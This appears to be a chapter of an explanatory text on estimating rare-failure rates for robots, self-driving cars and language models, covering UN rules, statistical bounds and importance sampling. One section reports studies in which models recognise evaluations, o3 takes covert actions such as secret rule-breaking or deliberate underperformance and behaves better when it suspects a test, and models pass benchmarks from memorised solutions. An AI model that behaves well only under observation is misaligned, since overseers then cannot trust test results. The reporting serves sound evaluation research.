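Passing every scenario in a catalogue doesn't give a failure probability, because the catalogue doesn't specify how often each one occurs. A footnote to the regulation suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data. To compare a vehicle with that target, a manufacturer would also need to know how many cut-ins and crossing pedestrians the vehicle meets in an hour.

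### What the rules require for self-driving cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The rules consist of a UN Regulation for approving vehicles and a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the second as requiring tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

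The rules leave much of the choice of scenarios to manufacturers. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group says the approach relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of the UN Regulation, also on GlobalAutoRegs, allows these tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the domain are useful for checking that a car stops safely in conditions it can't handle, but they shouldn't count towards its failure probability in normal use.

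UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates may refer to the two different texts. The Global Technical Regulation also needs national action, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national rules or give notice of why it can't. China's draft mandatory standard, which includes standardised test scenarios, was going through approval in June 2026, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026).

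### How much can a wrong mix matter?

Suppose the test contains the right scenarios in the wrong proportions. Let f(ψ) be the policy's failure probability in scenario ψ, and let p_use be the deployment distribution, the probabilities of the scenarios in real use. The failure probability in use minus the failure probability in the test is

Σ_ψ [p_use(ψ) − p_test(ψ)] f(ψ)

Some scenarios are more common in use than in the test, and others are rarer. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the total gain equals the total loss. This total is called the total variation distance:

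d = ½ Σ_ψ |p_use(ψ) − p_test(ψ)|

The failure probability rises most if the policy always fails in the scenarios that became more common and never fails in the ones that became rarer. It then rises by exactly d. It falls most in the opposite case, again by d. For any policy, therefore,

|failure probability in use − failure probability in test| ≤ d

For the fast delivery policy, moving from 5% to 30% wet floors raises the probability of a wet floor by 0.25 and lowers the probability of a dry one by the same amount, so d is 0.25. The failure probability rises by 0.125, from 0.025 to 0.15. This is half the increase the bound allows, because the policy fails on only half its wet runs and the bound also covers policies that fail on all of them.

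If the tester knows the highest and lowest values of f, the bound becomes d × (f_max − f_min). For the fast policy, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For the careful policy, which falls on 1% of wet runs, it is 0.0025. A policy that does almost equally well everywhere is therefore safe to use even if the tester has the mix badly wrong.

The basic bound isn't much help when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 0.1% of test runs and d is 0.02, the bound allows a failure probability of up to 2.1% in use, which is 21 times as high. To guarantee a failure probability below 0.2%, the tester would have to know the mix well enough to keep d below 0.001.

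Estimating the mix that accurately is hard if there are many kinds of scenario. Suppose the hospital distinguishes 1,000 equally common combinations of route, floor, crowding and time of day. Even with a random sample of 10,000 real deliveries, the sample proportions will differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of about 0.13. Fewer and broader categories are easier to count, but each covers a wider range of conditions, so "wet floor" might mean a damp patch in the survey and a flood in July.

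### Missing scenarios and faulty simulators

A tester can calculate d only over scenarios on the list. Suppose the list has dry and wet floors, but in 1% of real runs someone has left a cable across the corridor. The distance between the true distributions includes that 1%, so the theorem still holds, but the tester's figure for d leaves it out. If a share u of real runs falls outside the list, the failure probability in use is

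(1 − u) × (failure probability on listed scenarios) + u × (failure probability on the rest)

The second failure probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If the robot always trips over cables, the careful policy's failure probability with 5% wet floors rises from 0.05% to about 1.05%, and no one could have predicted this increase from the original test.

The hospital can at least estimate how much its list leaves out. Using a rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, it can divide the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 20 kinds of situation each appear once in 1,000 logged runs, it would estimate that about 2% of future runs will involve a kind that isn't in the log. The rule can't identify those situations or predict how the robot will cope with them.

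The bound also assumes that f is the same in the test and in use. If the simulator's wet floors have too much grip, the fast policy might fall on 30% of simulated wet runs instead of 50%. With 30% wet floors in both places, d is zero, but the simulator gives a failure probability of 9% and the real one is 15%. Adding the simulator's error to the bound gives

|failure probability in use − failure probability in test| ≤ d + Σ_ψ p_use(ψ) |f_real(ψ) − f_sim(ψ)|

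The second term is the simulator's average error over the scenarios the robot meets in use. A better survey of floors does not reduce it. The tester has to run the real robot in at least some of the same scenarios and compare the results with the simulator's.

### Reusing old results

If the mix changes but the scenarios don't, the hospital can often reuse its old test. Suppose it ran the fast policy 950 times on dry floors, with no falls, and 50 times on wet floors, with 25 falls. It then learns that 30% of its floors are wet. It gives each old run the weight

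w(ψ) = p_use(ψ) / p_test(ψ)

A wet run gets a weight of 0.30/0.05, or 6, and a dry run gets 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The 25 falls now count as 150 in 1,000 runs, which gives the correct failure probability of 15% without any new tests.

The new estimate is less precise, because it depends on only 50 wet runs. Its standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 1,000 fresh runs drawn from the new mix. (Importance sampling uses the same weights on purpose, to spend more test runs on scenarios where failures are likely.)

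Reweighting fails for a scenario that the old test never included. If the hospital opens a wing with ramps, p_test for ramps is zero and the weight is undefined. A program that averages the weighted old runs will still output a number, because it has no ramp runs and so never computes that weight. If 10% of deliveries will use a ramp, the missing results could add 0 to 10 percentage points to the failure probability, so the hospital has to test the robot on ramps.

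### A short test when the weights are uncertain

Suppose the hospital knows only that either 5% or 30% of the floors will be wet, and wants a single score for the fast policy. If it gives wet runs a weight of 17.5%, halfway between the two, the score is 8.75%. This is 6.25 percentage points from the correct figure in either case, and any other weight would make one of the two errors larger. A choice that minimizes the largest possible error is called minimax.

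*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to choose both the test cases and their weights. Its algorithm, RPOSST, is for developers who have many policies to compare and too many test cases to run on each. It starts with a table of results for some existing "tuning" policies on every case in a large pool. It then searches for a few cases whose weighted score is close to the score on the whole pool, even though the future policies and the developer's eventual weighting of the pool are unknown.

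The algorithm treats this as a game between a player who designs the test and an opponent who tries to show that it is inaccurate. A round of the main version works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a small number of test cases and their weights.
2. The program draws N pairs at random, each made up of a tuning policy and a possible weighting of the full pool.
3. The opponent, who can see the test, keeps the k pairs for which its score is furthest from the full score.
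4. The program picks one of those k pairs at random, and the designer loses points equal to the error.

Over many rounds, the designer shifts weight towards the cases that would have reduced the error. A smaller ratio of k to N means more caution. For example, keeping the worst 1 of 100 pairs prepares for nearly the worst case, while keeping all 100 minimises the average error.

If the list of pairs is finite, the program can calculate the average error over the worst fraction exactly instead of drawing samples. Morrill and colleagues prove that the test it finds is then nearly as good as the best possible test of the same size. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it. The guarantee covers the tuning policies and weightings that the developer supplied. It extends to a new policy only if that policy's results are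 a mixture of the tuning policies' results. Even the best possible test may be inaccurate if it has to be very short.

They tried RPOSST on a simple overtaking game, on records of matches between poker programs, and on one-on-one races in the video game Gran Turismo 7. In each, they chose the test without using some of the policies, then measured how accurately it scored those policies. RPOSST did about as well as or better than simpler methods. It had a clear advantage on the hardest policies to score in one of the two poker competitions and in the races. In the overtaking game, simply choosing two cases to minimise the largest error, with equal weights, worked about as well.

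The racing pool had 46 opponents, and RPOSST reduced it to two. One opponent won about half its races, so it separated strong policies from weak ones. The other was weaker and helped to pick out the very worst policies, which lost to it, and the very best, which almost always beat it. The test with two opponents put the same three policies on top as the test with all 46. (One of the three was a built-in driver with an overpowered car.)

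This reduction in testing is impressive, but it was shown for win rates, and racing skill is probably easy to summarise in a few numbers. When Morrill and colleagues scored a collision as −1, every method had larger errors and RPOSST lost its advantage. Failures may be harder to summarise than skill, since one policy may crash on wet corners and another when a car overtakes it. A short test can help a developer choose which policies to examine further, but it would be poor evidence that the chosen policy rarely fails.

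### Can a learned simulator find the dangerous changes?

When it is impractical to run many tests on a real robot or build a simulator, a developer can use a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. A policy can then act inside these predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether seven such models predict which small changes to a scene will make a policy fail.

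They first ran policies in a conventional simulator while varying an object's position, orientation or size, one at a time. They looked for neighbouring settings, such as two positions a few centimetres apart, whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points over ten runs each. They chose 60 such pairs in RoboTwin and measured the success rates again with new random seeds, so that a lucky first result wouldn't distort the comparison. Each world model then ran the same policy ten times in both settings of every pair.

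| Change to the scene | Best model's accuracy on which setting is worse | Accuracy when the simulator is run again |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 95% |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% |

No model was best at all three. Ctrl-World had the highest score on size but got only 35.9% on orientation. Some scores are below 50% partly because the models often predicted no difference, which counts as wrong.

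In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the models also predicted a smaller difference in success rate than the simulator produced. In one task, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs where success changes sharply, so a world model's average error over ordinary scenes is probably smaller. But those sharp changes matter for deciding where a robot can safely work. A developer who relied on one of these models would probably overestimate the range of scenes in which the robot is safe. It seems more sensible to use world models to suggest scenes for testing, and to measure the failure rate in a conventional simulator or on the robot.

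### Scenarios that no policy can solve

If a hospital bed blocks the only corridor until the time limit has passed, no policy can deliver the parcel. Such scenarios put a floor under the failure probability:

failure probability ≥ total probability of unsolvable scenarios

Suppose this happens in 2% of runs, and the floor is wet in 5% of the rest. The fast policy then fails in about 4.5% of runs and the careful one in about 2.05%. More training can't bring either failure rate below 2%.

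Removing the blocked corridors could make the difference between the policies clearer, but it is hard to prove that a scenario is unsolvable. A single success shows that a scenario can be solved, but even after a hundred policies fail, one that works may still exist. If the developer removes every scenario that current policies fail, their failure probability drops to zero whether or not they are robust.

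European rules use a formula to decide which collisions a car must be able to avoid. When another vehicle cuts in, the time to collision is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. An automated vehicle has to avoid the collision if this time is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the strongest braking assumed, ρ is the 0.1 seconds needed to begin braking, and τ is the time needed to reach full braking. For an ordinary automated car, β is 6 metres per second squared and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, β is only 2.4, because hard braking could throw them over, and the limit is 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. If someone cuts in 40 metres ahead, the car has to avoid the collision but the bus doesn't.

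Whether a scenario is unsolvable therefore depends on what the vehicle is allowed to do and on when the scenario starts. The formula considers only braking after the other vehicle has cut in. A more cautious policy might have slowed down beforehand on seeing a queue in the next lane. Even below the limit, the manufacturer can switch the vehicle's strategy from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if it shows that this makes people safer.

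*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes the exemption for automated valet parking, so a car that parks itself must avoid every collision in its direction of travel. This requirement is much easier to meet in a car park, where the same rules limit the car to 30 km/h and let the manufacturer set a lower maximum for narrow areas.

The best reason to exclude a scenario from a test is that the system won't operate in it. If the drone stays on the ground whenever the wind exceeds 4.5 metres per second, it flies only in the three lightest winds of the grid, and its failure probability under the wind frequencies assumed earlier falls from about 3.2% to 0.8%. That reduction is real if the operator can measure the wind and the wind doesn't pick up during the flight. If the hospital can't keep beds out of the corridor, it should include blocked corridors in the figure it uses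 to plan deliveries. To compare policies, it can report a second figure without them or measure regret, which compares each result with the best one possible in that scenario.

### Policies that recognise a test

A test can have the right scenarios in the right proportions and still mislead if the policy behaves differently in tests. A robot's policy can do this without any concept of a test, for example because its network responds to a texture that appears only in the simulator. Language models can also infer from a request that it is probably part of an evaluation.

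In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, meaning that, given one random evaluation and one random real conversation, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. A human comparison group scored 0.92. The result shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they act on it.

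In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found evidence that models can behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

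A model can also recognize a test from memory. Some models passed flawed SWE-bench Verified tests because their training data included the solutions, so a user with a new bug can't expect the same success rate.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of test runs. If it fails with probability a when it recognises a test and b when it doesn't, the test measures

r a + (1 − r) b

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure probability in use is b, the probability that it fails when it doesn't think it is being tested. Suppose the measured failure rate is 0.4%, the model recognises 90% of tests (r = 90%), and it never fails the ones it recognises (a = 0). Then b is 4%, ten times the measured rate. If the model recognises every test, the results contain no information about b, and running more of the same tests doesn't help.

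A tester could try to estimate b from the runs in which the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Tests built from real requests are harder to recognise, although the tester still has to simulate the consequences of anything dangerous. Monitoring after deployment, which the UN rules require for self-driving cars, measures b directly, but it requires waiting for real failures.

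## How many test runs show that failures are rare?

Suppose the hospital has agreed on what counts as a failure and can draw scenarios in the right proportions. It runs the careful delivery policy 1,000 times, and the robot never falls. This is weaker evidence than it looks. When 5% of floors are wet, the policy's true failure probability is 0.05%, so it has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a fall.

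### When no run fails

A policy with failure probability p gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. For a 95% upper bound, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%, six times the careful policy's true failure probability. To show that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the hospital needs about 30,000 clean runs. One robot making 100 deliveries a day would need 300 days to complete them.

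*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the same formula, the 95% upper bound on the misgrading rate is about 0.11%, so the result is compatible with one failure in every 1,000 runs.

The 95% means that, whatever a policy's true failure probability is, the method gives a bound below it in at most 5% of tests. It doesn't mean that this policy has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the policy was to be safe before testing.

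A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. If the target is at most 1 failure in 10,000 runs, a policy that fails once in 20,000 runs has half the allowed failure rate, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To pass that test 95% of the time, a policy would have to fail only about once in 580,000 runs.

### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson bound uses the same reasoning. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have only a small probability δ:

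Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. When k is 0, only one term remains, which gives the equation above. The guarantee holds for any number of runs. The textbook alternative, which adds 1.64 standard errors to the observed rate, is unreliable when failures are rare, and it gives an upper bound of zero when no run fails.

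For the 4 falls in the hospital's log of 1,000 deliveries, the 95% upper bound is about 0.91%, more than twice the observed rate.

A tester who wants to reject fewer good policies can allow a few failures and do more runs. The table shows some options for demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a policy failing once in 20,000 runs passes |
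|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the hospital plans 30,000 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 47,400 runs, hoping to see no more. A policy with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

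The runs also have to be independent. For *CORE-RL*, GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before every run, so that nothing carries over from the previous one. Near-copies of a scenario add much less evidence than the same number of distinct scenarios. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios in which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving policy. Using n = 52 in the formula would give a bound of about 6%, but 4 clean runs can only support a bound of 53%.

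### Many conditions and many policies

GS and colleagues wanted one guarantee to cover nine combinations of noise. If nine independent bounds each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 61%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of error by the number of bounds, so each bound is allowed 10%/9, or about 1.1%. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 10%, even if the bounds aren't independent.

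The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar missed the 5% limit because this correction raises its 90% bound from about 4.9% to 5.1%.

The correction increases the number of runs only modestly, because the number of clean runs needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. For 50 conditions at 95% joint confidence, each condition needs about 2.3 times as many clean runs as it would alone. Repeating the test for every condition has a larger effect, multiplying the total by a further 50.

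Choosing the best of several policies creates the same problem. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, imagine 100 identical policies, each with its own set of test runs. The policies are equally good, but the one with the luckiest runs gets the lowest bound. If each bound holds with probability 95%, the lowest may hold with a probability of only 0.95^100, or 0.6%. To restore 95% confidence in the chosen policy's bound, they set the allowed error for each of m policies to

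1 − 0.95^(1/m)

For 100 policies, the error probability allowed for each policy is about 0.05%, and the upper bound on the failure probability after n runs without a failure rises from 3/n to about 7.6/n. It is simpler to choose a policy using one set of runs and then test only that policy on a fresh set, which needs no correction.

Repeated attempts at certification similarly increase the chance of accepting a policy that fails too often. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, accept a policy only if simulated tests find no violation and show, at 99% confidence, that violations occur in at most 1% of scenarios. By the formula for a clean record, this takes 459 runs. When an attempt fails, they train the policy further and start testing again from scratch, because the old runs tested a different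 policy. But if ten successive policies each had a violation rate just over 1%, the chance that at least one of them would pass would be nearly 10%.

### Why failures are easier to bound than returns

GS and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on each policy's average return, using Hoeffding's inequality:

average return ≥ observed average − (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where a and b are the lowest and highest returns that any run could have. They applied both kinds of bound to the same 10,000 runs. For the PPO policy on SafetyPointGoal with slight noise in its actions, the results were as follows.

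| | Observed | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 10.9% | at most 11.6% |
| Average return | 26.45 | at least −273.54 |

The bound on failures is useful, but on SafetyPointGoal the bound on the return is 300 points below the observed average, which makes it almost useless to a buyer. With the paper's n and δ, the square root is 0.015, so a gap of 300 implies an assumed range of about 20,000 points. The gap is the same on SafetyAnt, but it matters less there because the TRPO-Lagrangian policy averages about 2,880 points. Shrinking the gap on SafetyPointGoal to 1 point without narrowing the range would take 900 million runs.

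A failure indicator is always 0 or 1, so its range is known. Its spread depends only on the failure probability p and is small when failures are rare. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses this fact, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't. After 10,000 runs without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on p, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.03%. Getting the bound below 1 in 10,000 would take 150 million runs without a failure using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 30,000 using Clopper-Pearson.

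Any bound on the average return requires some assumption about the range of returns. Vincent and colleagues explain that without a limit on how bad a run can be, a rare and enormous loss could always make the true average worse than any bound calculated from the runs. Suppose a robot earns 60 points on every run except one in a million, when it loses a billion. Its average return is about −940, but it will almost certainly earn 60 on every one of 10,000 test runs. Vincent and colleagues use a more refined bound on the average than Hoeffding's, but in their experiments with 100 runs it was still somewhat loose, while the bound on failure probability was quite tight.

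However, a bound on failures doesn't reflect how severe they are, so the tester has to account for severity when setting the target.

### What simulated runs can guarantee

Running 30,000 tests may be practical in simulation. Vincent and colleagues' guarantees apply to any policy and any simulator, however complicated, as long as the runs are independent and the simulator matches reality exactly. They checked the method on 20 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, repeating a 10-run test 1,000 times for each policy. The tests accepted inadequate policies no more than 20% of the time, which was the error rate they had chosen.

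No simulator matches reality exactly, so they also derive a bound that allows for a difference. If the real failure probability is at most α higher than the simulated one, the tester can add α to the ordinary bound. After 30,000 clean simulated runs, a possible difference of 1 percentage point raises the bound from 0.01% to 1.01%. A million more simulated runs would barely lower this bound, because only real runs can show how large the difference is.

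### Finding failures with the help of weaker agents

Estimating a failure rate takes even more runs than showing that it is below a target. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures.

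Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with their simulated humanoid. After about 300,000 training runs, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would need more runs than it took to train the agent.

They reduced the number of test runs needed by training a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability that an agent fails from a given starting condition. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used the runs recorded during training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. The predictor also receives the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it can distinguish weak agents from strong ones.

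To search for a failure, they draw 10,000 random starting poses and run the humanoid only from the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeat this until the humanoid falls. For the driving task, they choose from 1,000 tracks at a time. The table shows the median results for five agents in each task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
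| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

The time savings are smaller because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Rerunning the poses that had caused falls in training would have taken about 10,000 runs to find a failure for a typical humanoid. For one of the five agents, this method never found a failure because the agent had learned to handle those poses.

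### Turning chosen runs into a failure probability

If the humanoid falls in one of 33 hand-picked runs, its failure probability isn't 1 in 33. The tester has to correct for the selection with importance sampling, which uses the same weights as the hospital used to reuse its old wet-floor tests. Let q(x) be the probability with which the tester picks starting condition x. The estimate from n runs is

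p̂ = (1/n) Σ_t [p_test(x_t) / q(x_t)] c_t

where c_t is 1 if run t fails and 0 if it doesn't. A starting condition that the tester picks ten times too often counts a tenth as much. The estimate is unbiased, because its average is

Σ_x q(x) [p_test(x) / q(x)] f(x) = Σ_x p_test(x) f(x) = p

where f(x) is the agent's true failure probability from x. This works for any q that gives some probability to every condition from which the agent can fail. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies.

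It might seem best to pick conditions in proportion to how many failures they cause, p_test(x) f(x). But Uesato and colleagues prove that the best choice is

q(x) proportional to p_test(x) √f(x)

The variance depends on the average squared result of a run, which is Σ p_test(x)² f(x) / q(x). At the best q, moving a little probability from one condition to another can't reduce this sum. That requires p_test(x)² f(x) / q(x)² to be the same for every x, so q(x) must be proportional to p_test(x)√f(x).

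Suppose a delivery policy fails in 0.01% of runs on dry floors and 10% on wet ones, and 5% of floors are wet. The table compares three ways to divide the test runs.

| Choice of q | Share of test runs on wet floors | Runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| p_test(x), as in real use | 5% | 1,000 |
| Proportional to p_test(x) f(x) | 98% | 1,000 |
| Proportional to p_test(x) √f(x) | 62% | 121 |

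Picking conditions in proportion to the failures they cause saves no test runs here. The tester almost never tries a dry floor, so the rare dry-floor failure gets a weight of about 51 and distorts the estimate. Using the square root reduces that weight to about 2.5. The square root matters only if chance affects the outcome. If each starting condition always led to success or always led to failure, f would be 0 or 1 and would equal its square root.

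In practice the tester doesn't know f and uses the predictor f̂ instead. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Draw a starting condition x from the test distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f̂(x). Otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Run the agent from x, and if it fails, add 1/√f̂(x) to a running total.
4. After n runs, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √f̂ over a large fresh sample of starting conditions.

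Only step 3 requires running the agent. The last multiplication makes the overall scale of f̂ irrelevant. If a predictor trained on weak agents gives four times the correct probability everywhere, √f̂ doubles everywhere and the doubling cancels out. So the predictor only needs to learn which starts are riskier than others, not how often the final agent fails.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three 95% of the time. The number fell from 11,000 to 750 for driving (about 14 times fewer) and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer). These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate requires the tester to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest one to find.

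They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 ordinary runs, 36 of the versions had never failed, so a tester could only have picked among them at random. The version they selected with the predictor failed less than a third as often as a random pick from those 36. The latest version wasn't the most reliable, since the failure rate had not fallen steadily during training.

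### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. For example, a weak humanoid and a strong one may both fall from poses that lean far forward, but at different rates. If training instead removes every fall that begins with a forward lean, and the remaining falls start from a twisted pose that the weaker agents handled well, the predictor will direct testing to the wrong poses.

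The formula stays unbiased in this case, but a tester usually does only one test, and it will probably underestimate the failure probability. Suppose half of an agent's failure probability comes from starting conditions that the tester picks only once in 100,000 runs, and the agent always fails from them. In a test of 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that the tester never tries one, and the estimate is then about half the true value. The calculated margin of error will look small too, because it comes from the same runs. If the tester does try one, its large weight raises the estimate to about 5.5 times the true value.

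Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictors covered the failures well, because otherwise the estimates would have varied much more. They could check this against the true failure rates, which they had established with 5 million ordinary driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, but a tester with a real robot has no known rate to check against.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that such estimates tend to be too low. They simulated an aircraft landing in gusty wind and trained a second agent to choose the gusts most likely to cause a failure. They then sampled gusts close to that sequence and reweighted the results. To avoid extreme weights, they drew a share ε of the gusts from the original distribution, which limits the weight at each step to 1/ε. But the weights multiply across steps,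 so with ε at 0.1, the weight of a 20-step landing could in theory reach 10^20. Drawing a share ε of whole runs from the original distribution, instead of a share of single gusts, would keep it below 10.

They also suggest doing separate ordinary runs to get an upper bound, even if none of them fails. This is sensible because the 3/n bound doesn't depend on the predictor. Uesato and colleagues propose running both methods side by side and using the ordinary estimate if the ordinary runs turn up several failures, which at worst doubles the number of runs. A hospital that doesn't trust its predictor still needs 30,000 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

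### Newer methods for robots and cars

Recent work on physical systems mostly refines these ideas. The Go2 evaluation uses importance sampling and includes some ordinary scenarios. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with a search for dangerous regions and certifies a failure probability for a whole set of starting states.

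For cars, the Driving Intelligence Test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Simulated drivers who behave realistically on average can still crash too often or too rarely. The test's designers therefore adjust how often the drivers make each kind of human error until each type of crash is about as common as in real statistics. They assume that crashes increase in proportion to the errors that cause them. This is true only for small changes, so they repeat the adjustment several times. Without it, running more simulations would make the estimated crash rate more precise but would not correct for the unrealistic traffic.

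Subset simulation is an alternative that needs no failure predictor. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes how it splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a car comes within 5 metres of another in 1% of runs, gets within 1 metre in 1% of those, and hits it in 1% of those, the crash probability is one in a million. The tester can estimate each 1% with a few thousand runs by restarting from the near misses. The method requires a measure of how close a run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether a run failed, so they didn't expect the method to work for them.

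### Rare failures in language models

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a service with a billion users can produce many failures even at a rate of one in a billion. Language models make rare failures easier to study because a developer can read the exact probability of every word the model might produce.

Some failures depend mainly on the input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers, and found that failures cluster on very few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. The model would calculate two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

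Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find these clusters. They started with random inputs, shifted the sampling towards the values that appeared among the failures, and repeated this. Importance sampling then corrected the failure rate for this shift. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random testing to reach the same precision. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

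The method can't start until the random inputs produce some failures. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to measure. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method for this reason and used weaker agents instead.

Reichherzer and colleagues do something similar for language models. Their main example is a model that developers fine-tuned to compare secret passwords safely. It fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. They reverse the effect of the fine-tuning on the probability of each word, and then continue in the same direction past the original model until failures are common:

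log p_α(word) = log p_base(word) + α [log p_base(word) − log p_tuned(word)] − constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. At 4.5, the altered model failed in 124 of 1,024 outputs, or about 12%. The researchers use the word probabilities in those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extend the trend down to −1.

For example, if each unit of α multiplies the failure rate by 5, lowering α by 5.5 units gives a rate of about 1.7 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned model. If the true factor is 6, the rate is 0.6 in 100,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the trend staying the same over a range in which nobody has seen a failure. Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three. They could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000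 labelled outputs, while direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands.

Importance sampling on the same outputs was more accurate for short expressions, which fail in only one way. For longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model didn't reproduce every kind of failure. The assumption that weak and strong systems fail alike is therefore a problem for language models too.

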